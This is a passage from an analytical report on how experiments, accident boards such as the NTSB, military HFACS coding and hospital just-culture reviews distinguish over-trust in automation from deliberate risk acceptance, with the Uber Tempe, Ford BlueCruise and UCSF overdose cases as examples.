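Yet the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They thought about 18% were wrong, three times the real share, and under the rule for when a check is worth making, that belief should have led them to check more. Skitka asked for these estimates after the session, so some students may have formed a lower opinion of the aid only towards the end. Even so, the estimates are not evidence that the students thought it nearly perfect.

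Other answers suggest a different reason for their errors. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks tended to follow more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66), as did those who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate (0.59). Someone who knew that the aid made mistakes but still handed it the job could hold both views. It is unclear whether students who rated the aid as more reliable made more errors, because Skitka's text and table contradict each other.

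Telling people to check did not help much in the second study, which had 144 students. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must, and explained to a third how people come to over-rely on such aids. The third group followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did having students share the monitoring in pairs instead of working alone. If the agency requires a colleague to countersign each approval, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a second check took place.

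None of these students knew the true error rate while they worked. Skitka's remaining three studies came closer to separating over-trust from risk acceptance, because participants were told how reliable each source of information was. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with engine trouble. The flight computer directed them to shut down one engine, but the gauges indicated that the other was failing. For each of 18 choices, Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right, from 50% to 90% of the time.

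Most of the students' choices followed the more reliable source, whether it was the computer or the gauges. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference. At least on average, automation bias disappeared once people had the error rates and the conflicting evidence side by side. Some students still leaned towards the computer over the 18 choices, and others towards the gauges.

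The stakes mattered more in a version set in a nuclear power plant. Here 61 students had to decide whether to order an emergency shutdown, which could leave thousands of homes without power. For half of them, the computer indicated a fault and the gauges did not; for the other half, the reverse was true. Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a fault and −0.38 when the gauges did, which means students followed the computer in 68% of choices in the first case and 31% in the second. They therefore chose to shut the reactor down in slightly more than two-thirds of choices in both cases. The preference for shutting down was stronger when they learned that a missed fault could release radiation.

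A student who shuts down the reactor on the advice of the less reliable source may trust that source too much, or she may be deliberately accepting a risk. In the second case, she knows that the alarm is probably false but accepts the risk of a needless power cut because she thinks a radiation leak would be worse.

Skitka concluded from these scenarios that people follow wrong instructions because they fail to check other information, not because they see it and discount it. Many students in the spacecraft experiments did open the other information, which complicates this conclusion. But most of those who could be tested in the second experiment hadn't taken it in, so inattention still seems the better explanation. The students in the scenarios had no moving target to follow and no readings to find. If records showed that the analyst had plenty of time and had the error rate and the letter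 in front of her, over-trust would become a less likely explanation for her approval, though Skitka's evidence for this comes from imaginary choices.

### Cadets and the public

A more recent experiment recorded people's answers before they received advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

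On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer the AI recommended in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages include trials where the advice was correct, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

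The cadets may have trusted the AI less because they were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public managed 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had more reason to listen to the AI. The gap in trust remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. The public sample also came from nine countries in 2022, three years before the cadets took part. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education and training with AI probably helped the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

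They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested for the task or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, whether it was an AI or a human. The young people in the public sample changed theirs about equally often whichever description they heard. So even if the agency can show that it told its analysts how well the system had performed in tests, a reviewer can't assume that this affected their decisions. A number might have had more effect than a general description, as it seems to have had in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment.

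Recording a first answer shows whether a person gave up a correct judgement, but not why. A cadet who changed his answer may have trusted the AI strongly or had little confidence in himself. To separate over-trust from risk acceptance, an experiment would need to give people the true error rate, record what they opened, and ask them before each decision how likely they thought that output was to be wrong. None of the experiments described here did all three.

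### What the laboratory leaves out

Wrong decisions in these experiments harmed no one, since even the professional pilots and the medical students in the prescribing experiment were working in simulations. The engineering students received €70 for completing the study, Skitka's undergraduates earned course credit, and the cadets got bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. A student who follows a wrong diagnosis because she is tired and wants to go home looks the same in the data as one who trusts the aid. Real stakes might make people check more carefully.

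The low stakes also make it hard for deliberate risk acceptance to appear, because the students had no organisation to accept a risk for and nobody they could harm. Experiments like this are designed to detect over-trust, so they are not evidence that deliberate acceptance is rare at work.

The spacecraft students also had no quotas. Other tasks competed for their attention, but no manager counted how many faults they cleared in an hour. An analyst with a daily target might skip a check that she would have made in a laboratory.

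Conditions differ too much for a reviewer to apply a laboratory error rate to an incident. In the two experiments in the table, the share of people who followed a single wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5% to 43%, even though both experiments used the same simulator and both groups had been warned to check. The rate among the agency's analysts could fall well outside that range.

Finally, the participants had no superior officer or head of department who wanted the system used. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that standing procedures could require military personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The researchers would attribute the resulting errors to decisions higher up the organisation, even if the operator's response looked exactly like automation bias. They suggest that experiments with teams could test this.

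## How do accident boards tell the two apart?

An accident board investigates after harm has occurred, usually with a less detailed record than a laboratory has. But it can return to the scene, question managers as well as the operator, and compare what happened with what the organisation had planned. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, has done this for several crashes in which a driver was supposed to supervise an automated system. One killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

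### Reconstructing the Tempe crash

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system in a modified Volvo. The system drove, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m., the car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

A board first secures the recorded data and checks one source against another. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators obtained the driving system's data, video from a camera facing the operator, and the log of a tablet she used to report problems. They compared Uber's speed and movement data with data from the Volvo's recorders and found that the two matched. The police got records from the companies whose video apps were on the operator's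 phone.

Investigators then put the sources on one timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
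| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she steers | Starts to steer |

The system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The next step is to reconstruct what the operator could have seen. Four nights after the crash, police repeated the scene at the same hour with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the same car, could see her from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance is a generous estimate. The NTSB more cautiously assumed that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the pedestrian until the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds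 before impact, and concluded that the operator would still have had time to brake. A reviewer with only the forward-facing camera's video could easily have cleared the operator, because the pedestrian appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have reacted in time.

Investigators also ask the operator why the action made sense at the time. They could usefully ask how often she expected to have to intervene and whether she expected the car to warn her first. In Tempe, the operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. But the tablet log recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes, the camera had filmed her putting a phone in the console before the drive, and her account had streamed a television show throughout the trip. An operator may contradict the records without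 lying, as the pilots did when they remembered cues that never existed, but her account was still a poor guide to what she had been thinking.

Finally, investigators compare the action with training and written procedure. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and could dismiss operators for it. Its three-week course covered the system's limitations and included exercises with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and she said she routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

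### What the Tempe evidence proves about the operator

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the system. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

The gaze data support the finding of complacency well. The operator was looking down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Nothing went wrong that time, so the finding doesn't depend on the crash having happened.

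The evidence is much weaker on why she looked away. To link the distraction to automation, the board cited research showing that people monitor reliable systems badly, but it had little evidence of how reliable she thought this system was. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She may have come to expect a warning whenever she needed to intervene. If so, she was wrong in an important respect, because the car gave no alert when it began suppressing its brakes. But it's also possible that she knew the system could miss a pedestrian and watched the show anyway.

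The board described the operator's 26.5-second look at her phone as "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". She chose to look, and she knew the rule against it, but that doesn't show that she considered the risk of hitting someone and accepted it. Even if she had, she wasn't entitled to accept that risk.

### Tracing the decisions upward

Uber had decided what the car would do if the operator wasn't watching. Its system could brake at up to 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision needed more than the limit, the system held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash, the system would only slow the car gradually and sound an alert. Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

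Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off in autonomous mode, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

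These choices left the operator as the main safeguard, and Uber had weakened that safeguard too. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that a second person could have spotted the hazard and would have reminded the operator of her duties.

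Managers had reason to doubt that a lone operator would always pay attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its checks of the in-car video were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, so the true number could be much higher. (That colleagues did the same thing also matters to the substitution test used in medical reviews.)

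Uber therefore knowingly traded off false alarms against late braking, and its own explanation is good evidence of that. It is less clear whether Uber accepted the resulting risk. The board found that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", and the company had neither a formal safety plan nor a dedicated safety manager. The board's account does not indicate that anyone worked out how often an operator would be inattentive while braking was suppressed. By ISO's standard, which requires an informed decision, Uber chose the individual parts of the risk but did not accept the combined risk. The broader US definition, which includes implicit decisions, would probably count Uber's choice as risk acceptance.

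The board listed Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Before resuming testing that December, Uber put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that detect inattention as it happens, turned Volvo's braking back on and stopped suppressing its own system's braking. All of these changes would help whether an operator trusted the car too much or knowingly took a chance.

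### When the procedure itself calls for trust

The Tempe operator broke a rule. Comparing an action with training can also reveal that the operator did roughly what the organisation had taught.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and much of their equipment for communicating with other units was still in transit. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

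The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, including its shooting down of a US Navy fighter in April. The board reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but most of what was flying over Iraq was friendly.

The crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error, but the case for automation bias is weak because they had little contrary evidence available and little time to look for more. The content of the training and the breadth of the system's classification rules are better evidence, and they support a finding that over-trust was built into how the army used Patriot. A finding that commanders had accepted the risk would require proof that they knew how often the system mistook friendly aircraft for missiles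 and judged that rate tolerable.

### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's latest findings concern ordinary drivers. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night. BlueCruise steers and controls speed, and it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they watch the road.

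In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds, the Ford driver looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4 seconds or less. He had been following directions to a charging station. The car had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact to watch the road. Its monitoring system still rated him as attentive in the final five seconds, because a forward glance of only 0.2 seconds reset its timer. An investigator who had only the system's rating would have missed the distraction.

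The NTSB concluded that the driver failed to respond because he was distracted and over-relied on the automation. The gaze record is strong evidence of distraction. For over-reliance, the board cited his brief glances, the earlier alerts, and evidence that he understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. He had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles and shown knowledge of the system when he spoke to Ford.

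That last piece of evidence could equally suggest deliberate risk acceptance, since a driver who understands a system's limits and looks away may be taking a known risk. The board also defines over-reliance to include using an automated system "without properly monitoring it", so once it found that he wasn't watching, the label applied regardless of what he believed.

The driver's beliefs about this hazard are uncertain. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the system's limits but did not specifically mention this one. So he could have known that he had to watch the road and still have assumed that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle.

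A comparison with his ordinary driving might have helped. If he looked at the screen just as much when he drove without BlueCruise, distraction would explain the crash better than trust in the system. But Ford's monitoring system records gaze only while BlueCruise is on.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, killed two men who had stopped in the left lane of a highway. The Ford was going about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated that its driver's blood alcohol was at least roughly twice the legal limit. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windshield for the last five seconds before impact, but a single image taken two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car, the system counted looking at the phone as looking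 at the road.

The board blamed impairment, together with distraction caused by "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. It inferred overreliance partly because it thought she had probably positioned her phone to avoid alerts. If she did, she was deliberately defeating a safeguard, which is closer to knowing risk-taking than to simple trust. But people also hold phones in that position because it is convenient, and alcohol alone could explain why she didn't react. The board did not interview her or have her phone to examine, and it could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. The test shows that the system would have missed her phone use, but there is little evidence that she trusted the car too much.

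The evidence about Ford's own choices is more direct. Ford told investigators that it had limited the cruise control's response to stationary vehicles because of false alarms and sudden braking in traffic. Uber had given a similar reason for suppressing its brakes. Ford's representatives also said they would not expect current emergency braking to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. Ford therefore knew about this kind of omission error, or at least understood its causes well, before it was asked to explain the crashes, and had chosen a balance between missed vehicles and false alarms.

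BlueCruise also let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, even when the car's speed-limit feature was on. The NTSB observed that this "allows drivers to accept responsibility for their speed choices" but relies on them to judge the risk, including the system's limitations, and did not consider it an effective safety strategy. Drivers can't make an informed decision about a system limitation that the manual leaves out.

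The NTSB distinguishes drivers whose minds wander from those who intentionally misuse a system. Its example of misuse is a driver in Mountain View, California, who was playing a game on his phone. Yet the board named inattention or distraction stemming from over-reliance among the probable causes in every earlier investigation of this kind of system. In several, it inferred the inattention from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard. It also put over-reliance in the headline of its public summary of the Ford cases. The board uses the term so widely that it is as imprecise as "complacency" was in the British study of track workers. That matters less for the board's main purpose, since a camera that detects accumulated glances would catch both kinds of driver.

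### Why boards keep their findings out of lawsuits

Federal rules describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties, and the agency does not assign fault. A US statute also bars using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from the accident.

Accident boards investigate to find out what happened and prevent a repetition, and people have less reason to guard their answers if those answers won't decide who pays. This matters particularly when a board has to tell over-trust from risk acceptance. If the benefits analyst says "I thought the system was right", she admits a mistake, but if she says "I suspected this one was wrong", she may lose her job. An interview that could lead to discipline therefore pushes her towards the first answer, whichever is true, and the agency ends up retraining people who didn't misunderstand anything.

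The protection has drawbacks. Injured people have to prove their case without the board's analysis, and courts apply their own tests in civil suits over driver assistance. A board can also leave open what an operator knew, because nobody's liability depends on its answer.

The bar on civil use also does not stop police from collecting the same records, as they did in Tempe, or prosecutors from bringing charges. Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver had been charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case was still pending. In San Antonio, the driver spoke to police and to Ford but declined the NTSB's requests through his lawyer. So in both Ford cases the board made a finding about a driver's reliance without being able to ask the driver about it.

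### Turning a finding into a code

The US armed forces record the causes of their accidents using a shared system of codes, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed it for the Navy, and Defense Department investigators have used it since 2011 (Sluss, 2024, *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*). It builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up.

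The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) is the current edition, meant for every occupation in the armed forces. The Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) Handbook Version 8.0* arranges causes in four tiers:

1. Unsafe acts
2. Preconditions to unsafe acts
3. Supervisory or leader influences
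4. Organizational influences

Each of these tiers contains individual codes, which the Air Force Safety Center's *DoD HFACS 8.0 Intro* calls "nanocodes". A military board coding the Tempe crash could put the operator's phone use in the first tier and her declining vigilance in the second. The unreviewed videos would go in the third, and the decision to remove the second operator in the fourth. A board can use several tiers at once, so it can blame both the operator and the company.

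Choosing within the first two tiers is harder. Wiegmann and Shappell's original scheme divided unsafe acts into errors and violations, and treated complacency as a mental state that could lead to either. A board needs different evidence for each of the four findings most relevant here, whichever code it chooses.

| Possible finding | What the board has to establish | In the benefits analyst's case |
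|---|---|---|
| Complacency or over-reliance | She checked less than was due, and why | She had time for 240 files, opened 90 and thought flags were almost never wrong |
| Ignored warning | She noticed a warning and dismissed it | She read a notice that the deposits might be a loan and closed it |
| Inadequate risk assessment | She considered the risk but misjudged it | She thought a stopped payment would cause a short delay, not an eviction |
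| Deliberate violation | She knew the rule and chose to break it | She knew that she had to refer doubtful flags and approved this one anyway |

The San Antonio case shows why warnings are hard to interpret. The car gave two alerts, but the driver did not recall any. He might have heard and dismissed them, or glanced up each time from habit without taking in why, and the log would be the same either way.

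A violation isn't necessarily risk acceptance. The analyst might knowingly break the referral rule because she over-trusts the system and is certain the flag is right. A board that stops investigating once it finds a violation would miss the over-trust.

Two boards could reasonably code such cases differently. *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April* (Mehringer, 2023) lists more reliable coding and more consistent reporting among the aims of the new version. This suggests the services thought both could be improved, but it does not measure how well coders agree.

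An organisation can measure this itself by having two reviewers code the same incidents separately, but the raw percentage of matches can mislead. Suppose each reviewer labels 80 of 100 incidents "complacency" and 20 "deliberate", and they agree on 70. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

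kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two reviewers agree on 70% of incidents but have almost no shared understanding of what separates complacency from a deliberate decision. If an agency used their labels to decide which analysts to retrain and which to discipline, an analyst's treatment would depend largely on who had reviewed the case.

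## How do medical error reviews tell the two apart?

After an error, many hospitals use a scheme called "just culture" to sort staff conduct into three categories, which largely determine whether a nurse or doctor receives sympathy, coaching or discipline. But the middle category, the one matched with coaching, includes both people who over-trusted a system and people who knowingly accepted the risk of relying on it.

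### Three kinds of conduct

ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, an article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, defines the categories this way:

- Human error is an unintended failure in how someone perceives, thinks or acts, such as swapping two digits of a dose. Managers should console the person and redesign the system.
- At-risk behaviour is a choice by someone who does not see the risk, or who wrongly thinks it insignificant or justified. Managers should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
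- Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a risk that the person knows to be substantial and unjustifiable. Managers should consider discipline.

The benefits analyst could fall into any of these categories, depending on what she was thinking.

| What the analyst thought | Over-trust or accepted risk? | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter doesn't mention a loan" (she skimmed it, expecting the flag to be right) | Over-trust | Human error |
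| "Flags are almost never wrong" | Over-trust | At-risk |
| "This one may be wrong, but stopping fraud is worth it" | Accepted risk | At-risk, if the reviewer thinks it wasn't worth it |
| "This is probably wrong and could ruin him, but I want to leave early" | Accepted risk | Reckless |

In the third row, a reviewer who agreed that the risk was worth taking, and that the analyst was entitled to take it, would find no fault. So the category depends partly on the reviewer's view of the trade-off. ECRI's other criteria put more knowing risk-takers in the middle category, at-risk behaviour. Reckless people usually put their own needs first and know that their colleagues don't behave the same way, while at-risk behaviour is often meant to help patients, colleagues or the organisation. An analyst who knowingly sacrificed a few claimants to protect the agency's budget would probably count as at-risk,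 the same category as a colleague who had no idea that flags could be wrong.

The article also warns against treating every knowing breach of a rule as reckless, because people often break rules without seeing the danger. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), David Marx, who is most closely associated with just culture, listed "knowing violations" as a separate category in 2001 but not in 2019.

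CRICO's *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a fatal case in which a pharmacist entered an order for ten times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The computer displayed a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum. The pharmacist overrode it and did not call the prescriber, although hospital policy required it. The override and the missing call are consistent with at-risk behaviour, if the pharmacist took the warning for another false alarm, and with recklessness, if the pharmacist believed the dose was dangerous but didn't bother to call.

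An algorithm from the University of Maryland Medical System divides the middle category more usefully, by whether the person mistakenly believed the risk was low or mistakenly believed it was justified. When someone has followed a system's advice, the first belief usually indicates over-trust and the second risk acceptance. The algorithm also separates people who weighed risk against benefit badly from those who never weighed them. A manager could then coach an analyst who underestimated the risk by showing her the true error rate. If an analyst already knew the rate, the manager would instead need to discuss how much harm a stopped payment does and who may decide to risk it.

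Someone who "believed the risk to be low" may not have over-trusted the system. *Culture of Safety*, a nursing textbook chapter from Open Education Alberta, classes it as at-risk behaviour when a nurse scans a drug, sees an error message, takes it for a technical fault and gives the wrong dose. That nurse trusted the scanner too little.

### Would a colleague have done the same?

James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, popularised the substitution test for judging whether a person deserves blame. The reviewer imagines replacing the person with someone of similar training and experience who has only the information available at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the individual makes little sense. Reviewers can also ask real colleagues whether they would have done the same.

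The test is a useful defence against hindsight, and it can show that a problem goes beyond one person. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the months before the Tempe crash, so the operator's conduct was not unique. (To know how typical she was, a reviewer would also need the number of operators who obeyed the policy.)

The test is weak when a whole department over-trusts the same tool. Every colleague would have approved the flag, so the analyst passes, and the reviewer may conclude that nothing was wrong with how she worked. She would also pass if everyone in the department knew about the errors and quietly tolerated them to keep up with the queue. The test assesses whether the analyst is to blame, and its result doesn't show whether the department over-trusted the tool or knowingly accepted its errors.

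The substitution test is also awkward to apply when colleagues would have made different choices. In the spacecraft experiment, 43% of the 42 assisted students followed the wrong diagnosis. A typical substitute would have rejected it, but it would be harsh to treat such a common mistake as a personal failing.

A reviewer can learn more from the test by using different substitutes. Of the 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, which is good evidence that the aid misled the others. The agency could likewise give the claimant's file to analysts in another office, without the flag or any mention of the eviction. If most of them noticed the loan while most of the analyst's own colleagues approved the flag, the reviewer would know that the tool was affecting the whole department. Asking those colleagues how many flags they thought were wrong would help show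 whether they had over-trusted the tool or knowingly accepted its errors.

### Reviews that look at the system

Other reviews try to avoid judging individuals. Investigators use root cause analysis to find what in the organisation allowed an error and what would prevent another. In *Double Dosing Rules*, a case on the US patient-safety site PSNet, a night nurse and a day nurse both gave a drug exactly as hospital policy dictated. The analysis traced the error to the new policy itself, so retraining the nurses would not have prevented another.

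When an error involves software, this kind of review tends to cover design, training and workload. PSNet's *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* describes a hospital where, after an error with the epilepsy drug phenytoin, managers changed the default on the order screen from three times a day to once. The new default protects any prescriber who accepts it without thinking. The hospital didn't need to establish whether the prescriber in this case had overlooked the original default or had seen it and assumed the computer was right.

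England's National Health Service has moved further away from looking for individual fault. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, replaced a framework under which hospitals routinely carried out root cause analyses of serious incidents. Hospitals can now choose from several methods, including full investigations and short team discussions. These reviews are for learning, and other processes deal with blame, liability and whether the harm was preventable.

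Investigators working under the framework often use a model with headings for people, tasks, tools and technology, the physical environment, the organisation and outside influences. Staff reliance on software fits under tools and technology. But no heading covers what error rate the staff expected or whether anyone with authority had accepted that rate, so investigators have to add those questions.

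As with accident boards, people may be more candid when a review won't decide their punishment. The drawback is that a reviewer can stop at a phrase such as "alert fatigue", which means that staff have stopped responding to warnings because they get so many. That explanation may justify fewer warnings, but it doesn't show whether a doctor thought a particular warning was false or never read it.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

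In 2013, a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, interviewed the people involved for his book *The Digital Doctor*. His account describes their thinking in unusual detail, though he interviewed them after they knew the result.

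The mistake began on the order screen. A pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change her order so that the dose would be 160 mg, or one tablet. Salber explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the system defaulted to the last unit used, which was milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The resident typed 160, meaning the whole dose, but the computer treated it as 160 mg per kilogram, or one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. He weighed about 38.5 kg.

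The system then warned her that the dose was far too high, and she dismissed the warning. ALiEM's *Book Club Digital Doctor* suggests she did so because most alerts she had seen before were unnecessary. Colleagues had also told her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). She presumably thought she had ordered one tablet, so an overdose warning would have looked like another false alarm. If so, she could not have knowingly accepted the risk of giving 38. She would very likely pass the substitution test too, since her colleagues had recommended ignoring the alerts.

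*The Pharmacist*, in The Digital Doctor, explains that a pharmacist had to approve every order before it reached a nurse, and the pharmacist approved this one. He had just asked for a correction, so he may have expected the new order to be right. We have too little evidence about what he looked at to conclude more than that.

The order passed to a robot, introduced in 2010, that packed and bar-coded the tablets. The pharmacist told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the human check on the robot because the robot was so accurate (quoted on Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog). Managers had evidence of that accuracy, since the hospital's director of pharmaceutical services reported no medication errors in the first 350,000 doses (UCSF School of Pharmacy, 2011). If the robot's true error rate had been higher than about 1 in 117,000, a run that long without an error would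 have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

But that figure was presumably based on whether the robot packed what the order specified, and by that measure the packets holding 38½ tablets were correct too. The hospital had good grounds for accepting the risk of packing errors, but a pharmacist who checked the robot's work might also have noticed an absurd order. If the hospital never considered that, it didn't accept the risk of losing this second safeguard.

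The nurse was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. She had been at the hospital for 10 months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large to her, and she considered asking the head nurse but decided not to because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the first packet, and the scan confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets.

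The scan reassured the nurse, but it did not verify the order, which would have required evidence from outside the ordering system. PSNet's *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety* explains that bedside scanning confirms that a nurse has the right drug for the right patient, and can link the drug to the order. The scan could not show whether the order was sensible. The half-cup of tablets in front of her was better evidence of that.

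This looks like strong automation bias, because she noticed the contrary evidence and followed the system anyway. Her guess about a research programme suggests she was looking for a reason the dose might be correct, which fits over-trust better than a decision to risk harming the boy. But if she still had doubts after the scan and kept quiet to avoid interrupting the busy head nurse, trust in the computer is only part of the explanation. The boy's mother had also told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before his procedure, so he had less reason to object.

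People can accept absurd quantities without any encouragement from a machine, so Carr goes too far in arguing that the sealed, bar-coded packaging "pretty much guaranteed" that the San Francisco nurse would set aside her doubts. In another case on PSNet, a nurse misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin as 8,000 mg and gave a fatal dose, an amount that would fill 32 vials instead of the four the order needed. The number of tablets in the San Francisco case is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. The order of events is stronger evidence, because the San Francisco nurse had a doubt, scanned the packet and then went ahead.

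| Step | Best-supported finding | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Resident enters the dose | Human error | Proof that she had noticed the unit |
| Resident dismisses the warning | At-risk behaviour, from distrust of alerts | Proof that she had read the dose in the warning |
| Pharmacist approves the order | Undetermined | A record of what he checked |
| Managers drop the check on the robot | Accepted the risk of packing errors only | Minutes in which they discussed wrong orders |
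| Nurse gives the tablets | Over-trust, with pressure not to interrupt | A remark that night that she still thought the dose was wrong |

According to Skeptical Scalpel (2015), in *The downsides of automating health care*, the hospital's own root cause analysis blamed an overly complex ordering program, the nurse's unfamiliar ward, a busy pharmacy and alert fatigue. It also mentioned a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. Several of these findings suggest obvious fixes, but the last covers two different problems. A nurse may trust the computer and need better information about its limits, or may doubt it but be afraid to speak up and need managers who will listen.

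### What override reasons record

An override is a recorded decision to go against a system's recommendation or dismiss its warning. Many prescribing systems prompt the doctor to give a reason for each one. These entries are medicine's closest equivalent to a routine record of deliberate risk-taking, because each includes a risk, a person and a justification.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) tested how far such reasons can be trusted. The researchers studied warnings about dangerous drug combinations at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, prescribers had to cancel the order or choose a reason for overriding the warning from a short list. The researchers took 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the results may be worse than they would be for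 the average prescriber.

Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. They then searched the patients' records for evidence that the stated reasons were true.

| Reason chosen | Cases checked | Confirmed by the record |
|---|---|---|
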